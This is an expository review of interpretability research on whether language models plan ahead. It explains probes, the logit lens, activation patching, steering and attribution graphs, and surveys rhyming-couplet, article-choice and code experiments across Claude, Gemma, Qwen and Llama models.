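Everyone in this dispute agrees that the next-token loss has the right minimum. In the example, an ideal predictor gives 44 a probability of 1, and any other prediction has a higher loss. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it needs partial solutions that already lower the loss. The standard path-star task has hardly any such solutions between guessing the first node and tracing the whole arm. A theorem about the ideal predictor can't show this problem because it doesn't cover how training reaches the minimum.

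Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same problem. In their example, a man turns on his friend and later reveals that he is a double agent who failed on purpose. Once the revelation is in the context, a model can predict the resolution from it without learning that an author has to decide on the secret before writing the betrayal. They conjecture that a model trained this way would write arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations for them. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or at least very limited, given how little it takes to make the graph task learnable.

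Ordinary text probably offers more partial solutions than a star graph with arms of one fixed length. Choosing "an" before "accountant" takes one word of lookahead, ending a sentence well takes several, and leading up to a rhyme takes most of a line. This variety resembles the training on mixed arm lengths that worked. But those runs failed more often as the arms grew longer, which suggests that language models will learn to look a few words ahead much more reliably than to set up a twist many pages away.

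## How experiments look for plans inside a network

Rhyming couplets are a good test of how far ahead language models have learned to look, because setting up a rhyme requires looking ahead most of a line. In an invented example, a model has just read "The thunder gave the town a fright," and is about to write "and no one slept a wink that night." At the line break, the next token is "and", while "night" is eight tokens away. A model that plans would already represent "night" at the line break and use it to choose the words in between, whereas one that improvises would look back at "fright" only when it reached the rhyming word.

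### Probes

To build a probe for this example, a researcher gives the model about a thousand first lines with various rhymes and lets it complete each couplet. For each one, the researcher saves the hidden state h at the line break and the last word that the model wrote. The probe turns h into a probability for every word in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the recorded words more probable and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new couplets and repeats the procedure for other layers and positions.

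Testing on new couplets is essential because a probe can memorise the couplets it was trained on. Each hidden state of Qwen3-32B contains 5,120 numbers and the model's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, so the probe's weight matrix W has about 778 million entries. Ma and Rui trained such probes on only 1,000 couplets.

Accuracy on new couplets also needs a baseline. If many lines end in "night", a probe can do fairly well by always predicting common rhyme words. Ma and Rui compared their probes with simple word frequencies and found that, on ordinary text, the probes were no better than the frequencies at predicting the token eight places ahead. They also trained probes at later positions to see whether the line break was special. Another useful baseline would be a probe given only the word "fright". If it did equally well, the hidden state might contain nothing about the rhyme beyond the sound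 of a word already in the text.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, made an early attempt to read several future tokens from one hidden state. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City", and they asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York". A linear map from a middle layer predicted the token after next correctly about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which relies on counts of neighbouring tokens. The best method was correct just over 48% of the time. It inserted the hidden state into the model's run on an unrelated prompt that they had trained to bring out the information.

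This figure overstates how much information about future tokens a single hidden state contains. In the second run, the model also receives the tokens in between, so it predicts "York" with "New" already in its input, and its remaining layers help compute the prediction. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average. Accuracy was 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where it was at least 90%. Many of the future tokens that can be predicted from a hidden state may therefore belong to stock phrases and names that are nearly fixed once they begin.

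Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model never uses. If the model predicts "night" by attending directly to "fright", a probe can detect a copy of the rhyme sound at the line break even though that copy has no effect on the prediction.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no training. A language model normally applies an output matrix to its last hidden state to get a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. At the word "that", just before the rhyme, it might show the score for "night" passing the score for "morning" halfway through the network.

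At the line break, the logit lens would mostly show candidates for the next token, such as "and". Finding "night" among them would be informative, because the logit lens uses no trained probe that could have learned to turn "fright" into "night". Its absence would mean little, since the network may store the word in a form that the output matrix can't decode. Pal and colleagues could read later tokens best from the middle layers and the next token best from the last. A variant called the tuned lens trains a linear map to translate between layers, but that map, like a trained probe, may compute part of the prediction itself.

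### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a hidden state. In the example, it takes four steps:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the line ending in "fright".
2. **Altered run.** The model reads "The thunder gave the town a scare," which calls for a different rhyme, such as "air". The researcher saves the hidden states.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the "fright" line again, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at the line break, in one layer, with the one from the altered run.
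4. **Measurement.** The model writes the second line many times, and the researcher counts how often it rhymes with "scare".

The researcher can also keep the second line fixed up to its last word and compare logits. If m is the logit of "air" minus the logit of "night", the patch score is

score = (m_patched − m_clean) / (m_altered − m_clean)

If m is −4 in the clean run, 6 in the altered run and 1 in the patched run, the score is 0.5, so the patch produced half of the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patch can overshoot or push the model in the opposite direction, giving scores above 1 or below 0. This measurement detects small effects, but it can't show whether the patch would have changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In the example, it would also be biased, because "slept a wink that" makes "night" more likely whatever the patch does.

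The choice of alteration determines what the experiment can find. "Scare" means almost the same as "fright" but sounds different, so a change of rhyme is probably due to sound. If the altered line were "The sunrise gave the town its light," both runs would have the same rhyme, and patching could not show where the model stores the sound. Patching might still show where the model stores the topic, which could affect whether it writes "night" or "bright". Replacing a hidden state with zeros removes all its information, so it would disrupt the output whenever the model needs that state to write a sensible line. Ma and Rui used zeros as a control, along with a hidden state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither control often produced the target rhyme, so the effect of their real patches came from the rhyme word and not just from disruption.

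The position of the patch also matters, because patching an early layer at "fright" is almost the same as editing the prompt and would change the rhyme even in a model that improvises. A patch at the line break is more informative if it works, but it can fail because later positions can still attend to the original "fright". Other parts of the network may also compensate for a change. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists this self-repair as a known complication. Ma and Rui saw no measurable effect in Gemma-3-27B when they replaced the output of any single attention head at the line break, but they saw a large effect when they replaced the outputs of five heads together.

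Path patching isolates one route through the network. In the first run, the researcher replaces only the hidden state at "fright" and records what a chosen attention head then sends to the line break. In the second run, the researcher restores the original hidden state and inserts only the recorded output. Any change in the rhyme must then have come through that head.

Successful patches can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can create hidden states that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the unnatural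 state may activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway may produce the rhyme the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that researchers have shown such dormant pathways to be possible but disagree about how common they are.

### Steering and suppression

Steering uses an average over many lines instead of a single altered run. To make the "scare" line lead to "night", a researcher collects first lines from both rhyme families and computes

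v = 1.5 × (average h for "-ight" lines − average h for "-are" lines)

The researcher then adds v to the hidden state at a single token, such as the line break, and lets the model continue. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) built their vectors by averaging over 85 lines per rhyme family. Averaging removes much of what is particular to each line, so the vector mainly represents what the rhymes have in common. They found that multiplying the vector by 1.5 or 2 before adding it worked more consistently than adding it unchanged.

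Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model generate that word again. In the example, the prompt would be only "and no one slept a wink that". If the model produces an "-ight" word more often here than after lines written for other rhymes, the remaining words make the rhyme more likely even without "fright" in the prompt. Applying the same test to steered lines shows whether steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

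A strong push can create behaviour the model wouldn't show unaided. Pushing hard enough towards "night" might put the word into a shopping list, but that would only show that the network responds to that direction, not that it had been planning. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by 7 in their couplet experiments, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that used factors of up to 15. A steering vector that works may also differ from anything the model produces naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not identify a unique internal representation.

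Suppression is better evidence of what the model does unaided, because it removes something the model itself produced. If deleting a representation of "night" at the line break changes the whole second line, the model was probably relying on it. But many experiments go beyond deletion and multiply the representation by a negative number, which adds a push in the opposite direction.

Hanna and Ameisen used random features as a control in their experiments on "a" and "an". Deleting these features sometimes made the model worse, but amplifying them didn't make it better. Breaking a behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than producing the right one. An intervention is also more convincing if it works at close to natural strength than if it needs a large multiplier.

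### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse features offer a way to explore. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train an auxiliary network to describe the model's activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this for a hidden state. A transcoder does it for a computation, by imitating a multi-layer perceptron, the part of each transformer layer that works on one position at a time:

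z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the input, z lists the feature activations, and f is a simple function that sets many of them to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. For instance, Nainani and colleagues apply the logit lens to a feature's direction to see whether it promotes a later token.

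Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine such features into attribution graphs. They replace the model's perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of every later layer. In the example, they would start from the output "night" and trace back to the features that contributed to it. If a "rhymes with -ight" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "night" feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so they prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes and losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. If a "night" feature is active at the line break and contributes to words in the second line, this suggests that the model is planning. The researchers then test this by suppressing the feature in the original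 model.

The method requires a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, its first release used a simpler kind of transcoder with separate features for each layer. Testing every feature individually is also impractical. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token prompt gives about 42 million combinations to check.

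The replacement model also differs from the real one. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although Ameisen and colleagues had left out the easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add error terms for whatever the features miss and copy the original model's attention patterns. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than single links.

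Copying the attention patterns is a particular problem for rhyme, because the graph may show that information moved from the line break to the end of the second line, but not why the model attended to the line break. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one arithmetic feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected that the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent "night is coming" might only detect that the last line ended in "fright". Published examples are also not typical. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts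 they tried, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs.

### Statistical measures and training comparisons

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that mutual information avoids confusing what the model represents with what a probe has learned. But mutual information can be high simply because the prompt influences both parts of the computation. It is also an average over many texts, so it can't show whether a model planned a particular couplet.

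Comparisons of training regimes, such as the experiments with myopic training, also measure averages, so they can't identify what a model computed in advance on a given line.

### What each method can support

Whether an experiment can show that a model compares alternatives or pursues a goal depends more on the experiment's design than on the tool. For the couplet, a test of comparison would change how the model ranks "night" against "light". A test of a goal would force an awkward word into the second line so that the model can't reach the rhyme in the usual way. The table assumes that each method has suitable controls.

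| Method | Information present | Information used | Alternatives compared | Goal pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | No | No, but it can find several candidates | No |
| Logit lens | Yes, if the output matrix can read it | No | No, but it can find several candidates | No |
| Mutual information | Yes, on average | No | No, but it can detect unused options | No |
| Activation or path patching | Yes, for the contrast tested | Yes, if the patched state is realistic | Only if the patch changes a ranking and the choice follows | Only if the model also finds a new route when the usual one is blocked |
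| Steering | Weak evidence | Shows that the model can use it, not that it normally does | Only if it changes a ranking and the choice follows | Only with a blocked route |
| Feature suppression | Yes, if the label is right | Yes, if the output stays coherent | Only if the feature ranks candidates | Only with a blocked route |
| Attribution graph | Yes, if the label is right | A hypothesis to test in the original model | Can suggest candidates and what ranks them | No |
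| Comparison of training regimes | No | Shows only that preparation helps on average | No | No |

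## Plans found inside language models

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "rabbit" as the last word of its couplet about a carrot. Important parts of the attribution graph for "rabbit" ran through the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had at first expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the last word because it rhymes with "grab it" and fits the subject of the line.

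### The rabbit couplet

In the graph, the end of the first line activates features for its sound, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features are active at the line break and contribute to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the output. Because an attribution graph describes a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude itself. At one token position at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppression could hardly have mattered elsewhere, since the two suppressed features were active only there, but adding "green" could in principle have pushed the output toward that word from any position.

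The plan also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which help produce "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. The earlier words changed to fit the new ending, as backward planning requires.

This result also resembles the test of blocking a route to see whether the model finds another. The model still produced a rhyme without its preferred word. However, "habit" was already active as a candidate, so the model may have just used its second choice. That would require ranking words, but not comparing the lines they lead to.

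Lindsey and colleagues then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its second line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line leads up to "green" well but no longer rhymes. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

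The 70% measures how often an added plan controls the line, not how often Claude makes its own plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their 30-million-feature transcoder may have missed some of the planned words, or the model may not always plan. As Maar and colleagues point out, the study also didn't analyse the last word of the first line, so the line break may not be the only place where the model represents the rhyme.

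Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The paper introduces a method that turns hidden states into sentences, and applies it while the model completes a couplet. The sentences describe a plan to end on "rabbit". By itself, this shows only that information about the ending is present early. The 2025 paper also used this rhyme, so the model may have seen the published example in training.

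### Steering 23 open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's hidden states, so the independent tests use models with public weights. Maar and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 23 Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and set aside 20 first lines from each for testing. For each test line, they sampled 50 second lines with steering and 50 without.

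Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except for two models that rhymed poorly to begin with, the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering at the line break had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word.

In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The wording changes from the third word on, and the new words suit the new ending. Maar and colleagues measured this effect across many couplets with their regeneration test, in which the model supplies the last word again without seeing the first line. Every model returned to the intended rhyme family more often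 than chance. Steered lines predicted their new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines predicted theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with about a billion parameters or more.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a model can beat chance by looking only a few words ahead. For example, "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely whatever comes before it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads. Setting only these heads' outputs to the values they have under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four example couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they usually make a significant difference only near the end of the second line. This suggests that the model prepares its closing phrase rather than the whole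 line.

Topic may also explain part of the result. Many "-ight" words concern light and darkness, so a vector averaged over lines ending in them may encode that topic as well as the rhyme sound. A second line about darkness makes "night" more likely even if the model has not planned a rhyme.

### Two small models that choose late

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's position experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using cross-layer transcoders published by other researchers. Gemma never rhymed after only one line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after a complete couplet. Jacopin therefore used four-line prompts that left out only the final word. One of them ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The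 probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.46. The effect peaked at the last position in 70% of 136 combinations of prompts and rhymes.

Jacopin replicated the sharp dependence on a single position, but not Anthropic's planning site. The effective position in these models is the last one, directly before the rhyme. An improvising model would also have to choose the word there, so the result is compatible with improvisation. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented the result as a replication of Anthropic's site. In a July correction, Jacopin acknowledged that the sites differ and that interventions at the line break did not change the rhyme in these models.

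A larger follow-up by Jacopin had the models compose 8,640 whole lines. Adding a word's feature at the line break almost always determined the next token, but the effect was gone six words later. Activation patching, which doesn't depend on a transcoder having the right features, also revealed no plan at the line break. Jacopin concludes that these small models choose the rhyme when they write it, but describes the earlier plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because Claude 3.5 Haiku is, by Jacopin's estimate, a hundred to a thousand times the size of the models tested.

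In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens showed rhyming words appearing in layers 11 to 14 and fading before the output. Jacopin calls this "search without commitment". The words are at most candidates, because the experiment doesn't show that the network ranks them by the lines they would complete.

### Gemma-3-27B and the line break

Ma and Rui's study, which ran the same tests on 14 models from three families, shows most clearly the difference between having information about a rhyme and using it. For the probes, they gave each model the first lines of 1,200 couplets by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and let it write the second lines. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes at the line break predicted this word far better than probes on general text predicted a token eight places ahead, which they did no better than word frequencies. When writing a couplet, the models therefore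 carry more information about the ending than they usually do about a token that far ahead.

This information was also concentrated at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the line break's advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line break had no clear advantage in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it did in the largest ones. Judging by the probes alone, all three families seem to learn to plan as they grow.

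Patching produced very different results. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of first lines. The lines in each pair differed only in their last words, which were close in meaning: "fright" and "fear", "grief" and "pain", "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", and "dark" and "night". They replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the other line in the pair, then sampled the second line 20 times. The table gives the share of samples that rhymed with the other line's last word when they patched every layer at that position.

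| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When Ma and Rui patched single layers in Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word had influence in the early layers but lost it around layer 30. The line break gained influence at the same depth, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. By about halfway through the network's 62 layers, the information from the rhyme word has reached the line break, and later tokens read it from there.

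Attention heads carry information about the rhyme word to the line break. Three heads at the line break direct at least 95% of their attention to the rhyme word, but replacing the outputs of all three changed almost nothing. Replacing five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. Path patching, which isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break, produced it 57% of the time, or 90% of the peak for a single layer. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect. Replacing more heads eventually lowered the rate, to 32% with fifteen.

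The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between models. With only five prompt pairs, the 95% interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The listed prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not change how the line began. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, which tests forward planning. The regeneration test by Maar and colleagues provides evidence that the words before the rhyme lead up to it in Gemma 3 27B.

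Both groups found an effective line break in this model using separate sets of prompts. Ma and Rui confirmed their result with steering vectors, which produced the new rhyme there 85% to 95% of the time. Model size alone doesn't explain the effect, because Gemma 2 9B has it and the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Nobody has identified the difference in architecture or training that explains it.

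A patch at the line break can fail even if the model uses rhyme information from that position, because the original rhyme word may outweigh the patched copy. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention. When the second line could attend to neither the rhyme word nor the line break, the model could no longer rhyme well. When they blocked only one of them, the model still planned well, though the words before the rhyme pointed to it most strongly when nothing was blocked. The two positions therefore partly substitute for each other. The same experiment on Qwen3 and Llama-3 would show whether those models can rhyme using the line break alone.

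### Looking back at the rhyme word

If most models ignore the line break, the simplest possibility is that they improvise rhymes by looking back at earlier words. The model would store the sound of "fright" when it reads the word, along with much else about the text, and retrieve it only when it needs a rhyme.

This explanation accounts for much of the evidence. The couplet rhymes because the model looks up the sound that ended the first line when it chooses the last word of the second. A probe can find the rhyme at the line break because attention has copied the sound there along with other information. Patching the last word of the first line changes the ending because it changes what the model later looks up. Under this explanation, the model stores information about earlier text but doesn't plan the ending in advance.

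Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit of roughly this kind in Qwen-3. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. The larger models show little sign of the rhyme at the start of the second line. Later in the line, features that detect its approaching end become active and direct attention to the end of the first line. The model then carries the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stays active until the model writes a matching word.

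Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B rhymed perfectly about 60% of the time. When they changed the model's rhyme features at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their definition of forward planning. But the wording the model produced after this change didn't make the new rhyme more likely, so they found little backward planning.

This result seems to contradict the finding by Maar and colleagues that every model's wording favours its rhyme, even though both studies tested the Qwen3 family. However, Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it supplied the last word. With the rhyme already available, a model can complete almost any line, so a small effect of the wording would be hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only the wording could favour the rhyme. Their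 test is more sensitive, but it also counts cases where only a set phrase just before the last word favours the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of such short plans too. Some circuits contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered models with such features on simple children's stories, the models often produced the word itself. Only a few outputs were also coherent and adapted to fit the word, with a whole phrase such as "in the night", though larger models did this more often. Few couplets contained these features, and the effect depended heavily on the steering strength. Still, the features make it plausible that both results hold, because the open models of up to 14 billion parameters may look ahead by a phrase but rarely or never plan a whole line.

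A model can look back and look ahead at the same time. It could fetch "-ight" at every token and use it each time to choose a word that leads towards "night", without storing a plan at the line break. A model could also copy "-ight" to the line break and not use it until the end of the line, so the handoff in Gemma-3-27B could by itself be a change in where the model stores the rhyme sound. To distinguish planning from either kind of storage, an experiment has to show that the words before the rhyme depend on the rhyme. Claude's couplet gives the strongest evidence of this because the features at the line break represented a particular word that was not in the prompt, and suppressing them changed "like", which comes before the rhyme.

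### Articles, verbs and answers

Choosing "an" before "accountant" removes much of this ambiguity, because the noun isn't in the prompt and the article comes before it. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often Qwen-3 models chose the right article in sentences that suggest a particular noun. Every model was usually right when the noun needed "a", but only the 14-billion-parameter model was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

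Smaller models sometimes have information about what comes next but don't use it to choose earlier words. In the task about dogs, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Features for the coming noun also appeared in models that often chose the wrong article. Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features fivefold on sentences where a model had made this mistake. This made the correct "an" much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It had almost no effect where the answer was "a", which a model can produce by default. The mid-sized models also had far fewer of these features active when they wrongly chose "a" than when they correctly chose "an". These models seem to have part of the mechanism but fail to activate it reliably.

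Experiments on other kinds of agreement worked for "is" and "are" but were less successful for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". In the Spanish experiments, the planning features responded to the English noun, which has no grammatical gender to help choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common and reduce the training loss most. English articles, for example, are much more common in ordinary text than rhyming couplets.

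Maar and colleagues studied the choice of "a" or "an" in models' answers to questions. They paired nouns such as "elephant" and "whale" and steered each model from one to the other before the answer began. In all 23 models, this changed both the noun and the article. For example, steering towards "whale" produced fewer answers with "an". Maar and colleagues count this as backward planning. But every pair has one noun that takes "a" and one that takes "an", so the steering vector may contain a preference for the article itself and could change it without involving the noun. This is a serious possibility because Hanna and Ameisen seldom changed the article when they steered with the noun's own features.

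Longer plans in prose are harder to find, partly because few ordinary sentences have a predetermined ending. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) sets one by having a model write, for example, a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". When asked for fewer than eleven words, the model almost always produces exactly the right number. At 24 words, the median error is still less than four words. To do this well, the model has to construct the sentence so that "telescope" fits as the last word at the requested length. Because the prompt supplies both the word and the length, the task tests how a model reaches a given ending, not whether it chooses one in advance.

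### Computer code

In a program, an early choice often commits the writer to a later one. Nainani and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B on the first 60 short Python exercises that its instruction-tuned version could solve. Their test for planning requires a feature to promote a later token and to change the text leading up to it. They classified 13 exercises as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They found no clear rule for which exercises involved planning, and the model sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next.

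In one exercise, the model has to write a program that finds the largest number a list of digits can form. Its solution sorts the digits first. Just before the model writes the program's first word, "digits", a feature in layer 17 already promotes "sort". When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the program began with "max_num" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed its tests. This is good evidence that the upcoming "sort" influenced the choice of "digits", although the two words are almost adjacent.

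Some other cases are less convincing. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, the correct formula multiplies n by n + 1 and n + 2. Suppressing features for "2" made the model write an incorrect recursive program instead. But the earliest of these features was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. The network has done very little computation at that point, so the feature is unlikely to represent a plan for the formula. Suppressing it may have disrupted the program for some other reason.

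The same model improvised the couplet about the carrot. Given the prompt Anthropic had used, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues checked each prediction in the line and found no feature that met both of their criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model combined cues from the first line's sound and its theme of compulsion. This is the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. The finding agrees with Jacopin's results on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, obtained with different prompts and a different kind of feature.

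### Routes through small graphs

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained networks from scratch, each on a single task, so they could compare what different kinds of data require of a network. On the artificial grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's hidden states and later predictions fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On routes of four nodes, however, the prompt's hidden states had more information about the third node than about the second.

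That order suggests working backwards from the goal, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note, but it may have a simpler explanation in this task. The goal is always the same token, so the network can find candidates for the third node by looking for edges that contain that token. Finding the second node takes another step. The network may have done the easy part of the search early without having worked out a complete route.

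By these measures, training networks to predict several tokens at once seems to improve planning on longer routes but not on shorter ones. On four-node routes, these networks were right 88% of the time, compared with 92% for networks trained on next-token prediction, and held relatively less information about the unused correct route. On six-node routes, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for next-token training, and their ratio of information about the unused correct route to information about the decoy was 1.82, compared with 1.45.

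### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement concerns which result should count as a plan. In couplets, one question is whether a change at the line break can change the rhyme. Another is whether the earlier words make that rhyme more likely. The models give different combinations of answers:

| Model | Can the line break change the rhyme? | Do earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|
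| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in the examples examined |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, more than chance |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes, more than chance |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | No sign in the carrot couplet |
| Qwen3, up to 14B | Little or no effect | More than chance, but not in the test with steering left on |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Almost never | Not tested |

The claim that planning is universal depends on the weaker reading of the last column, in which a few words of preparation count as planning. Claims that only one or two open models plan are based on the middle column, which covers where the model stores the rhyme. The studies conflict much less when these two criteria are kept separate. Nearly all the models use the first line's rhyme, many adjust the words just before the ending, and few have a usable representation of the rhyme at the line break.

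Planning also depends on how far away the planned word is. Qwen-3 14B looks one word ahead to choose "an" but shows little planning over a line. Gemma-2-2B meets the criteria on some programs, where the planned token may be only a few places away, but fails them on the couplet. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models plan better, but comparisons across families are unreliable because the methods also differ. Transcoder features exist for only some models, and a probe or steering vector can succeed where a search for individual features finds nothing.

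None of these experiments shows that a language model compares complete lines or programs before choosing one. The closest evidence is the pair of candidates in Claude and the competing plans that Nainani and colleagues found in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. On the tetrahedral exercise, the model had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. The "2" and the minus sign compete for the output, but the experiment doesn't show that the model evaluates where each would lead.

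### Post-training as a confound

The most detailed example of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both it and Claude Opus 4.6 are commercial models with post-training. Hanna and Ameisen use instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models in their main experiments, and Ma and Rui don't specify which versions of their models they used. Any planning in these models could come partly from post-training.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained with rewards on its own outputs faces more pressure to plan than one trained with teacher forcing, because it has to continue from its own mistakes. Under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the true "an" as its next input and can then predict "accountant" easily, so the error adds to the loss only at the article. A model trained with rewards would lose the reward for a whole couplet if it wrote a line with no possible rhyme.

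Comparisons between versions of the same model are therefore more informative. Maar and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3 32B, whose base version isn't public. The instruction-tuned versions rhymed more often and scored higher on most measures of planning. But all these measures rise with rhyming ability, so part of the improvement may come from these models following the request for a couplet more reliably. Base models also passed the regeneration test. Steering at the line break also worked in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, so instruction tuning didn't create that mechanism.

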